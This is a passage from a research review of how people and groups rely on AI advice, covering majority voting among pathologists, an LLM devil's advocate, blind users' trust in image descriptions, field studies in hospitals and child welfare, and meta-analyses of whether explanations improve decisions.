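The evidence that groups spread responsibility is weaker. After learning the outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame on a pie chart. When a decision was right, group members gave themselves less credit than individuals did, relative to an equal split, and gave the program more. When a decision was wrong, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how they divided the blame. These ratings came after the task, so they cannot show whether members had checked less because others were there.

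Discussion may have had one benefit, a smaller racial gap in accuracy. Individuals judged 48.4% of Black defendants correctly and were about 14 percentage points more accurate for White defendants, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. But other measures of fairness did not differ significantly between groups and individuals, and each person or group judged only six cases.

### Pooling votes without discussion

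A group can also combine its members' judgements without any conversation. Suppose three people decide independently and each accepts a piece of wrong advice with probability *q*. The majority will accept it with probability

*q*² × (3 − 2*q*)

Majority voting makes a group less likely than an individual to accept wrong advice if *q*, the individual's chance of accepting it, is below one half, and more likely if *q* is above one half. When *q* is 0.265, a majority of three accepts wrong advice about 17% of the time. When *q* is 0.53, the figure for individuals in the reoffending experiment, the majority does so about 55% of the time. The real groups followed wrong advice 68% of the time, so conversation or the need for consensus probably added to the effect of voting. The comparison is rough because many groups had two members and some cases were more misleading than others.

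Gu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Majority voting of doctors improves appropriateness of AI reliance in pathology*, tested voting with 32 pathology professionals, from medical students to specialists. The participants searched 48 images of brain tumours for dividing cells, which help doctors grade a tumour, first alone and then, at least three months later, with an AI that marked suspected cells. The researchers afterwards formed groups by drawing random sets of participants, who never met as a group, and kept only the cells that more than half of a group had reported.

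| | One pathologist with AI | Three with AI, by vote | Nine with AI, by vote | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.97 | – |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Both of Schemmer and colleagues' reliance ratios improved significantly with three voters. Pathologists who accepted a false alarm from the AI were usually outvoted. But the AI's false alarms attracted more agreement than other mistakes, so voting offers less protection against an error that the AI suggests to everyone.

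The rise in self-reliance from 0.74 to 0.96 probably overstates the benefit. For a single pathologist, the ratio counts cases that this person judged correctly without AI, whereas for a group it counts cases that the majority judged correctly without AI, which are likely to be easier. The significance tests also treat the 100 random groups of each size as independent, although the groups overlap because they were drawn from the same few participants.

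The gains in accuracy were smaller. Precision improved significantly only with five or more voters, and recall did not improve significantly at any group size tested. Even when nine pathologists using the AI voted together, their precision was lower than that of the AI alone and their recall was barely higher. Participants could use the AI only in the second round, after receiving a report on their errors in the first, so some of what they learned may have carried over despite the long gap. Three of the 32 kept the AI switched off for nearly all the images, and the researchers left them out of the analysis.

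Each AI marking had a card that pathologists could open to see a heat map, confidence scores, the likely stage of cell division, and similar cells. On average, participants opened the cards for 14.5% of the markings and looked at them for about four seconds. Fourteen of the 29 who used the AI never opened one. Gu and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and present voting as an alternative to explanations, but voting saves no time overall because several doctors must examine the same image.

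### A language model that argues back

Groups sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate by arguing against the favoured view. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) notes that such arguments lack authenticity and can threaten the advocate's acceptance in the group. A language model does not risk its acceptance, so Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-3.5 in a second experiment on reoffending, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*.

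The 350 participants formed 120 groups of two or three. Members made their own predictions before seeing the AI's, discussed the case, and could then change their answers. The majority's answer became the group's decision. The researchers had built a flawed AI by leaving Black defendants with few earlier offences out of its training data. In the experiment, it was right on 37.5% of cases with these defendants and 62.5% of the others. It was right on 75% of the practice cases, which included none of these defendants, so it looked more accurate than it was.

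The language model argued against either the AI's prediction or the majority's first answers. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion whenever a member took the side it opposed. Four sets of groups each had one combination of these conditions, and a fifth set had no devil's advocate.

Only the version that argued against the AI throughout the discussion raised accuracy significantly, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047), or probably about five to seven percentage points. With four versions and several measures, one result this close to the significance threshold could easily arise by chance. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

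The gain came mainly from cases similar to those in the AI's training data, although groups most needed a warning in the other cases. The language model was given the defendant's profile and the AI's prediction but no information about the gap in the training data. Chiang and colleagues suggest adding that information, so that the model would have a specific reason to doubt the AI instead of objecting to every prediction alike. The behaviour descriptions in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment gave their readers this kind of reason.

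The groups with the most persistent critic of the AI had the best results but rated their own performance lower than groups in any other condition did. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did (3.82 compared with 4.41 on a five-point scale), and their discussions were much longer. The critic sometimes repeated itself or asked about facts that nobody had, and some participants mocked or ignored it. Newer models might argue better, but the discomfort may come as much from the constant disagreement as from the quality of the arguments.

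### Several AI advisers and one person

The opposite arrangement, with one person hearing several AIs, separates the influence of a majority from the influence of other people's presence. In the first study of *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Each participant judged 50 cases in one of these tasks, answering before and after hearing one, three or five AI advisers. Every adviser was right 70% of the time and gave a short written reason based on the three features that weighed most in its prediction.

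Decisions were more accurate with three advisers than with one in the income task (73.7% right compared with 70.6%) and the dating task (medians of 68% and 64%), but the difference was not significant in the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

How often people changed their minds depended on whether the advisers agreed. The table shows the condition with three advisers. "Split" means that two advisers disagreed with the third, and the advice is the majority's view.

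| Task | Wrong first answers corrected: unanimous / split | Right first answers given up: unanimous / split |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% / 46% | 79% / 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% / 31% | 58% / 25% |
| Dating | 59% / 37% | 68% / 35% |

Unanimous advisers led people to correct more errors but also to abandon more right answers. With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced how often people switched to the majority's answer, from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The drop in the income task was not significant. When the advisers split three to two, people became less confident and no more accurate than they had been alone.

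Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this partly to pressure to conform. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. But average ratings of pressure were low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who felt more pressure followed the advisers significantly more in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Many people may simply have counted votes, which was reasonable here because unanimous advisers were right more often. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, agreement persuaded people even though it carried no information.

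However, counting votes can mislead when the voters are not independent. All the advisers for a task were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so they would make some of the same mistakes. A display of five AI opinions needs to show how much they rely on the same data, because users cannot tell this from the opinions alone.

In a second study, the researchers gave three advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone. This had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed the advice. An AI that takes part in a human group may also have less influence than a colleague. According to Chiang and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues found that people gave an AI a secondary role even when it could discuss and vote as their equal, because it interacted poorly with the group.

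### Who received an explanation

Only some of this research varied the explanations. In *Human-AI collaboration for UX evaluation* (CSCW 2022), Fan and colleagues studied 24 evaluators who looked for problems in recordings of people trying out a product. They varied whether the AI explained how it had identified a problem and whether it worked synchronously or asynchronously with the evaluator, according to *AI in HCI Design and User Experience* (2023). The researchers simulated an AI that performed well, which suits a comparison of designs but is a favourable setting for explanations. The evaluators collaborated with the AI, not with each other.

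*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) tested explanations of restaurant recommendations for a group. Participants' understanding did not differ significantly between text explanations, text with graphics and no explanation. Those without an explanation already understood the recommendations fairly well, perhaps because they could see the group members' ratings and the restaurants recommended earlier.

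| Experiment | Who decided | What they saw besides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, 2023 | Two or three people, by consensus | The AI's record on practice cases |
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | Two or three people, by majority | The AI's record on practice cases; in four of five conditions, a language model's objections |
| Gu and colleagues | Three or more pathologists, by pooled votes | Explanation cards on request |
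| Tsuchiya and Baba | One person with up to five AIs | A written reason from each AI |
| Fan and colleagues | An evaluator with an AI | An explanation of how the AI found a problem, in some conditions |

The groups that discussed their decisions saw no explanations of the AI's predictions, while the pathologists saw explanations but did not discuss them. These experiments therefore cannot show whether explanations help a group debate a decision or only make the AI's prediction more persuasive. The groups that predicted reoffending were also anonymous strangers without expertise who met once. Colleagues who know each other's strengths, or groups with a hierarchy, might use advice differently. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* describes the effect of AI on social influence and power in groups as understudied.

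None of these experiments tested what happens when one colleague passes an explanation on to another. A pathologist might open a card, see two marked cells and tell a surgeon that "the AI found a fast-growing tumour". The surgeon hears the conclusion without seeing the cells, and cannot tell which part came from the AI. Social transparency, a record of what colleagues did with earlier advice, would raise the same problem. To study it, researchers could plant errors in the AI's advice, show the advice and its explanation to one person, and have that person brief a second, who makes the decision. They could then compare briefings that link to the evidence with briefings in the colleague's own words.

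## Observation of deployed systems

In an experiment, researchers choose the cases, know the right answers and pay people to consider the AI's advice. People who use a system for their own purposes can ignore it, ask a friend instead or put the decision off, and the result affects their own lives. Researchers who observe them can see how advice and explanations fit into daily life and work. But they seldom know whether each piece of advice was right, so can rarely calculate the measures of appropriate reliance that experimenters use.

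### Explanations on a film site

One of the first tests of explanations took place on a working website, the film site MovieLens. Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl presented it at CSCW 2000 in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*. Collaborative filtering systems predict how much someone will like a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Herlocker and colleagues called these systems black boxes, because users saw the prediction but not the reasons for it, and added explanations to MovieLens.

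In a first study, 78 users rated 21 explanations of a single recommendation by how likely each would make them to see the film. On a scale from 1 to 7, a simple histogram of similar users' ratings scored highest, at 5.25. The recommendation scored about 4.5 without any explanation, and some explanations scored lower, so a badly chosen explanation can be less convincing than none. These scores measure how well an explanation persuades people to see a film, not whether they will enjoy it.

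The researchers then ran a month-long trial with 210 users. Of the 97 who answered the exit survey, 86% wanted the site to keep the explanations. That is about 83 people, or 40% of all participants. Users who liked the explanations may have been more willing to answer. The explanations did not measurably improve people's choice of films.

Herlocker and colleagues called this last result inconclusive, so the explanations may still have helped. Most people see few films in a month, and friends, reviews and what is showing nearby also influence their choices. A modest benefit from the explanations would therefore be hard to tell from chance. An experimenter could remove the other influences by making people choose from the site's predictions alone, but would no longer be studying how people normally choose films.

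### Descriptions of pictures that users cannot see

Blind people who rely on an AI to describe a picture may never learn whether the description was right, whereas people who follow a film recommendation find out whether they like the film. Blind people use a screen reader, software that reads aloud the contents of a screen, including a picture's text description (alt text) if it has one, so a heat map over the picture is no use to them.

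In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) watched six blind people use Twitter on their own phones. Hardly any pictures on Twitter had descriptions at the time, so the researchers set up an account with 14 tweets and added captions from Microsoft's image-recognition software. Six captions were mostly accurate, four left out important information and four were completely wrong. The researchers warned participants that captions would sometimes be wrong, and the captions included phrases such as "I'm not really confident".

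Participants still believed many of the wrong captions. In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people might say "our best days are behind us". The caption described a man doing a skateboard trick at night, but the picture showed Clinton walking onto a stage. One participant reconciled the tweet with the caption by imagining an older man on the skateboard. She had said that she only half trusted the captions and never passed on a picture until her daughter had looked at it, but she said she would probably have retweeted this one as a photo of a skateboarder. If the researchers had only interviewed her, they would have recorded her as a careful user. The researchers acknowledge that people may behave differently in everyday life, where she might have been able to ask her daughter.

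MacLeod and colleagues then ran an online test of caption wording with 100 blind and visually impaired people, who each judged ten tweets. Some heard how likely each caption was to be right, and others heard how likely it was to be wrong. Expressing this likelihood in numbers rather than words made no significant difference.

| Average rating | "80% chance that's…" | "20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's…" |
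|---|---|---|
| Caption fits the tweet: helped me understand the picture (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Caption does not fit the tweet: helped me understand the picture (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Caption does not fit the tweet: trust (1 to 3) | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Mentioning the chance of error made people more sceptical of captions that did not fit the tweet, but not of the others. The differences are small, and the tests appear to treat several ratings from the same person as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

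Two of the four captions that fit their tweets were wrong. The software mistook two otters for a bear in a tweet about wildlife, and pasta with pesto for broccoli in a tweet about special diets. The new wording helped people notice errors only when they were implausible. The stated confidence didn't help when it was wrong too. For example, the software reported 98% confidence that a picture of an alligator on a golf course showed a horse.

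Facebook tried automatic photo descriptions on a much larger scale. *Automatic Alt-text* (2017), presented at CSCW, describes a two-week trial with about 9,000 people who used the screen reader on Apple's phones. Unlike in most field studies, the researchers chose at random who received the feature, so they could attribute differences between the groups to it. According to Schiller and Farivar's *Accessibility Research* (2017), a report on the same project, 42% of people with the descriptions said it was extremely hard to tell what recent photos were about, compared with 73% of those without.

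About 550 blind or visually impaired people answered the survey, a small share of the sample, and those with the descriptions knew the feature was experimental. The question measured only whether photos seemed easier to understand. Neither the respondents nor the researchers compared the answers with the photos, so the survey could not show whether people had understood them correctly.

Facebook had tried including the system's confidence in each description but dropped it. People in early tests said it made the system feel ominous or robotic, and it made them believe the descriptions less. The company instead required the system to be more certain before mentioning something, and began every description with "Image may contain". MacLeod and colleagues, by contrast, wanted people to be more sceptical when a caption was doubtful.

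Facebook's solution replaces some errors with omissions. Hanley, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values*, reconstructed the rules from the company's public statements. Facebook started with 200 common candidates and removed 103, including anything to do with gender, which left 97 things the system could mention. Most required a confidence level of about 80%, and sensitive ones required up to 98%. A user who hears "Image may contain: two people, outdoor" cannot tell whether the photo shows nothing else, the system's confidence about the rest was too low, or the company had decided not to mention it. A list of what the system can and cannot name would be useful system-level information.

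The descriptions also left out why a picture mattered. For a famous photograph of President Kennedy in Dallas shortly before the assassination, the system produced "Ten people, car". Chancey Fleet, an accessibility advocate, called the feature "famously useless in the blind community", though the responses to Facebook's survey were more positive.

### Reading other people's photos and posting one's own

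The consequences of an error also affect how much people rely on a description. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences*, interviewed 12 people with visual impairments about posting photos on Facebook. One had stopped posting after a friend pointed out that a photo was sideways. Six worried that posting a bad or wrong photo would embarrass them and draw attention to their disability.

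Six of the 12 then used automatic descriptions of the photos on their phones for a week. On average, they used the descriptions to browse their photos six times and posted only twice, though some had nothing to share. The descriptions helped them recall events and delete blurry pictures. All six still preferred to have a sighted person confirm a photo before they posted it, even when they felt sure the description was right. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that posting the wrong photo makes a mistake public, whereas reacting wrongly to a friend's photo causes little trouble.

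These participants estimated the accuracy of the descriptions at 10% to 90%. The lowest estimate came from Susan, who had some sight. She could make out the people in blurry photos she had taken of them moving, but the system did not mention them. It had recognised human shapes, but its confidence was below the threshold for including them, and she saw the omission as a failure. She suggested that the system say a photo "probably" or "might" contain a dog, which resembles the wording Facebook had removed after its earlier tests. People may welcome signs of doubt when choosing which of their own photos to post, but find them annoying when scrolling through their friends' pictures.

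### Checking what a newer model describes

Blind people can now ask language models that process images follow-up questions, such as what a label says or where a button is. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app for two weeks in late 2024. The app used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the leading models, so current error rates are probably lower. The researchers could see the photos and conversations and checked the answers themselves, which most field researchers cannot do.

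The opening descriptions were good, and 91.8% contained no false information. The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. Of 549 questions that could be answered from the photos, the app gave at least partly false answers to 122 (22.2%) and no real answer to 81 others, mostly because it declined. Therefore, 26% of the answers it did give contained false information. Results were worst for questions about text, where 54 of the app's 118 answers (46%) contained something false, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg for a medicine.

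Participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and only 26 of 446 ratings were in the lowest two categories. Low ratings typically came from people who discovered the error at once by acting on the answer or asking someone sighted. For example, the app told one participant that a cheese had no visible blue mould, but a friend nearby could see it. Trust could reflect only the errors that participants noticed, and users normally don't notice when the app gets the dose on a label wrong. The participants were experienced users, and the researchers had told them not to base critical decisions on the app alone, so less experienced users might have trusted it more.

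Blind people have found their own ways to check AI answers. Alharbi and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, describe people who first try an app where a mistake would do little harm, use touch and their other senses, compare several apps, or choose when to involve a sighted person. These checks take time that sighted people don't have to spend, and designers seldom see this work. How people check also depends on the task. In *Say It My Way* (2026), participants trusted answers about the location of things less than other answers, and one asked about colours several times to see if the answer changed. They checked less often when the app read text. One assumed that it "would not invent information" about what was on a package. If the pattern in the diary study holds for such apps, people check least on the tasks where errors are most common.

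Background knowledge also helps people catch errors. A participant interviewed for *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement through knowledge of the subject, not through any doubt the system expressed. But people sometimes blame themselves for the model's mistakes. In *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants double-checked anything medical but often attributed minor errors to their camera angle or the lighting. Without feedback on the photo, they could not tell whether the photo or the model was at fault. Blaming the photo protects the system's reputation and keeps people from learning where the model tends to fail.

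Most apps give blind people little help in noticing AI errors. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) notes that they rarely show confidence or alternative descriptions, and cites a test of an object recogniser in which blind people noticed only half of its errors, even after repeated attempts. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) mentions a promising system that lets people explore an image in layers by touch, which made blind participants more sceptical of the AI's errors than captions did.

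Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, automated the habit of comparing apps. Their system prompts three models to describe the same picture three times each and shows where the nine descriptions agree and differ. To test it in a controlled study with 15 blind and low-vision people, they chose nine pictures that models often describe inconsistently.

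| | One description | List of nine | Merged description with a summary of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful claims reported per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Claims rightly reported as wrong or speculative, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly reported as such | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People reported nearly five times as many doubtful claims with the merged description as with a single one, and most of their suspicions were correct. However, nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one, which explains part of the increase. Inconsistency was the reason for 94% of the reports with the merged description. If all three models misread a label in the same way, this method would make people more confident in the mistake.

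### Hospitals and child-welfare agencies

Professionals face a similar problem when they cannot learn the right answer in time to use it. They also work to a schedule and are accountable for their decisions. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital who used AI tools to diagnose lung cancer, diagnose breast cancer or determine bone age. In all three departments, the tools often gave results that differed from the radiologists' first judgement without explaining why, which made the radiologists less certain.

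Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer regularly combined the AI's results with their own judgement. They used what Lebovitz and colleagues call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the tool's conclusion to their own knowledge. These practices took a lot of time, and the radiologists were already overworked. In the other two departments, radiologists either regularly ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

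Laboratory studies tend to hide the time it takes to read an explanation, because some experimenters set a minimum time for each case or exclude participants who barely look at the evidence. A radiologist with a queue of scans can skip an explanation, and many pathologists did so even in the experiment on majority voting. An explanation that helps people who have time to read it may therefore do little on a busy ward, unless it also makes checking faster.

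The hospital study cannot show how much the lack of explanations mattered. All three tools were opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why one department worked with its tool differently from the others. The departments also differed in disease, tool and staff, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences. A radiologist who weighs the AI's result carefully also does not necessarily make a better diagnosis than one who ignores it. Still, the study suggests that whether a department makes time for questioning results can matter as much as what the tool displays, which fits what pathologists said in interviews about needing to get to know a system.

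Child-welfare workers have information that their tools lack. Anna Kawakami and colleagues, in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), interviewed and observed workers at an American agency who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gives each report a risk score. The workers' use of the score depended on four things:

- what they knew about the family's circumstances that the model did not take into account;
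- how they compared the program's abilities with their own;
- pressure and incentives from the organisation to use the score;
- their awareness that the program's prediction did not match what they had to decide.

The last of these creates a problem for the usual measures of reliance. Suppose a score estimates the risk that the authorities will take a child into care within two years, while the worker has to decide whether the child is safe today. The worker may be right to override a high score, even if the authorities later take the child into care. The four-outcome table assumes that the score and the worker's decision address the same question, which they don't here. Listing the factors behind the score would not solve this problem unless the list also explained what the score predicts.

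Responsibility affects such decisions too. A worker who ignores a high score may have to explain why if a child comes to harm, whereas following the score offers some protection. Workers may therefore follow advice they don't believe, and an observer who sees only the decision cannot distinguish this from trust. Participants in online experiments rarely risk more than a small bonus.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of another such agency, criticises research on human-AI decisions for relying mostly on isolated trials in laboratories or on crowdsourcing sites. It calls for fieldwork that can reveal how organisational pressure, limited time and scarce resources shape decisions. But these influences act together in an agency, which makes the effect of an explanation hard to isolate. If workers override a score more often after a new explanation appears, a researcher has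 to rule out changes in staffing, managers' instructions and the families themselves before attributing the change to the explanation. Giving the explanation to some workers at random would remove much of this uncertainty, though colleagues in the same office might share it.

### Questions that people ask a chatbot

Most people who use AI do so outside any organisation researchers could visit, but some of their conversations are available to study. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026), Biswas and Lin analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections. One contains conversations that people shared publicly from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and the other contains ChatGPT conversations that people agreed to share with researchers.

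Biswas and Lin looked at 368,644 exchanges in which the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. A language model sorted the replies. For example, if an assistant wrote that applications close on Friday according to an official notice, a user might ask where that appears in the notice (checking), reply that the notice lists Monday (challenging), or carry on (accepting). Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

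The answers often invoked authority without giving anything to check. Phrases such as "research shows" or "according to experts" appeared in 31.9% of them, and a web address in 1.33%. A reviewer found that the program that searched for such phrases was right only about two-thirds of the time, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%, still some 16 times the share with a web address. The gap was probably smaller on users' screens, because the records do not preserve everything users saw. For example, the search service Perplexity presents sources with its answers, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the collection contain a web address.

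In the real conversations, the odds that users checked an answer rather than accepting it were only about 10% higher when it contained uncertain language. The experiment by Sun and colleagues would suggest a larger effect, since hesitant wording there made people clearly less willing to accept an answer. Chatbots hedge so often that users may have stopped noticing, and many hedges have nothing to do with the claim the user cares about. The comparison is also loose, because Sun and colleagues asked people to judge each answer, while a chatbot user who accepts an answer just carries on.

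When an answer included a web address, the odds of users checking it rather than accepting it were 1.73 times as high, and the odds of them challenging it were 1.86 times as high. Links may encourage people to look more closely, but assistants may also provide more links on disputed subjects or to users who have already asked for evidence. We cannot distinguish these possibilities from the records alone, but an experimenter could test the effect of links by adding them to some answers at random.

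Some people, or some tasks, produced far more questions than others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These sceptical conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) than in writing (5.2%), perhaps because users notice a wrong answer immediately when a program fails to run. A user who had just questioned an answer was about 25 percentage points more likely to question the next one. Most of that difference disappeared when Biswas and Lin compared replies within the same conversation, so it mainly reflects that some conversations were sceptical throughout. Experiments that assign people to different displays and report an average can miss such differences.

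The records also contain no clicks on sources or searches in other windows, so a user who opened the official notice and found the right date looks the same as one who believed the answer without checking. Biswas and Lin did not judge whether the answers were correct, and some users who challenged an answer may have been replacing a right date with a wrong one.

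## Reviews and meta-analyses

Observers in the field seldom know whether a piece of advice was right, so researchers who pool studies of joint human-AI performance use experiments. In a meta-analysis, researchers convert the results of many experiments to a common scale and average them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The usual scale is the standardised difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and one group averages 5 points more than another, the standardised difference is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

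### Whether a person and an AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, 65 of them with a simulated AI.

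Two years later, in *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to search, screen and read the papers and extract the data (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). The agents followed citations to 15,495 records and kept 420 papers with 1,955 comparisons. A model from a different developer rechecked 30 papers at each step. Its decisions matched the agents' for 90% of titles and abstracts and 83% of full texts, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

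| Person and AI together, compared with | 2024 pool | 2026 pool |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The two pools have almost no papers in common, but in both, AI helps people, and the pair usually does worse than the better of the two alone. The estimates in the first row may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments in both pools reported larger gains, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The 2026 estimate in the second row rests on only 171 comparisons because most experimenters did not test the AI alone.

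Results for human-AI pairs varied widely around the average. The table compares pairs in the 2024 pool with the human or the AI alone, whichever did better.

| Kind of experiment | Effect |
|---|---|
| Open responses, such as writing a text | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) |
| Decisions between options, or numerical estimates | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) |
| Tasks with images | 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) |
| Tasks with text | −0.17 (−0.47 to 0.13) |
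| Tasks with numbers | −1.08 (−1.28 to −0.89) |
| Person better than the AI alone | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) |
| AI better than the person alone | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) |

Only the row for cases where the person was stronger than the AI shows a gain that chance would not easily explain. In those cases, pairs did better than either alone. Pairs also did significantly better on tasks with open responses than on decisions, but only 34 comparisons involved open responses, and their average gain could be zero. Under this scheme, accepting or rejecting an extracted value is a decision, and writing a summary is an open response.

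To illustrate the effect of relative skill, Vaccaro and colleagues cite the experiment on behaviour descriptions by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. With hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. With birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. It may also matter that someone much less accurate than the AI has to follow nearly all its advice just to match it.

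In almost all these experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and the person decided whether to take it. Only three divided the work in advance. In one, Hemmer and colleagues trained a classifier to keep the images on which its confidence was predicted to exceed a person's and pass on the rest. Together, the person and the AI classified 84% of images correctly, against 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, by Lai and colleagues, people edited summaries drafted by an AI, and the results scored slightly lower than summaries people wrote themselves (5.5 against 5.8 out of 7). Three experiments are too few to settle much, but in the 2026 pool, some division of labour was also associated with larger gains, both over the person alone (p = 0.005) and relative to the better of the person and the AI alone (p = 0.031).

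### Whether explanations add anything

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found almost the same average effect in experiments where people saw explanations (−0.25) as in those where they did not (−0.21). Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might give explanations less attention and study the division of labour instead. Their comparison does not fully support that advice, because experiments with and without explanations also differ in tasks, participants and AI systems. They suspected that some of these factors interact but had too few studies to test this.

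A better test gives everyone in the same experiment the AI's prediction but only some people an explanation, then compares the groups. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled comparisons of this kind from nine articles, selected from 393, all on classification tasks with accuracy as the measure. People with AI advice and explanations did much better than people working alone (effect size 0.59). But in the 11 comparisons with people who saw only the prediction, explanations added just 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

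Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made the same comparison with three times as many articles and 7,706 participants. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16), which is just statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is less than one extra right answer in 100. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result, such as not describing how participants were assigned to groups. The gain was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk studies, where it was no longer significant.

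The form of explanation mattered little. The effect was 0.11 for weighted features and similar methods, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences between them could be due to chance. Haag argues that form is too coarse a category, since the same form may suit one task and hinder another.

Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag sometimes included such displays in the comparison group as part of ordinary AI advice. The averages from the two meta-analyses were still nearly equal.

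In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people working alone when a generative AI explained its output (p = 0.002). The comparison is between different experiments, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for their number, so they treat the result as a lead for new experiments. The result also doesn't show that explanations helped people spot errors, since people may just have followed the AI more often.

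### Trust and appropriate reliance

*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 90 studies, selected from 1,305 records dated 2017 to 2024. Most of the studies measured trust by questionnaire. The correlation between explainability and trust was about 0.2, though results varied widely between studies. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Even a strong correlation would not show that people trusted the right systems, since a persuasive explanation of a poor system would also strengthen the correlation.

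Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed ways to make people's trust in AI appropriate, including confidence scores, warnings and explanations. They found no agreed definition of appropriate trust, so they sorted the competing concepts by whether they concern a person's beliefs, intentions or actions. An average over all three would be hard to interpret, since trust and reliance can change separately. Their history of the field includes a 2008 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which people using a military aid for identifying friend and foe trusted and relied on it more if they knew how reliable it was. This suggests a benefit of giving people information about the system as a whole.

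Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 and kept only those with objective measures of appropriate reliance. This left 22 papers out of 729 search results, most of them from 2023 or later. Interventions, which include explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven papers and harmed it in five, while six papers reported no explicit effect.

This tally counts a small study that found no effect as much as a large one that found a clear benefit. A split of seven to five could also arise if the interventions made no difference on average. The papers also use different definitions: ten use the traditional terms of over- and underreliance, ten use measures like those of Schemmer and colleagues, and two use terms based on who dominates the decision. In twenty papers, participants decided in several steps, typically giving a first answer before seeing the advice, which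 can hide some overreliance.

### How an average near zero can hide real effects

Suppose researchers test explanations on two tasks. In the first, people decide whether a patient's daily dose is above 100 mg, and the explanation highlights the sentence in the medical report that gives the dose. In the second, people without medical training decide whether a tissue slide shows cancer, and the explanation is a heat map. Each task has 100 cases with two possible answers, and the AI is right in 60. Without explanations, people do equally well on both tasks.

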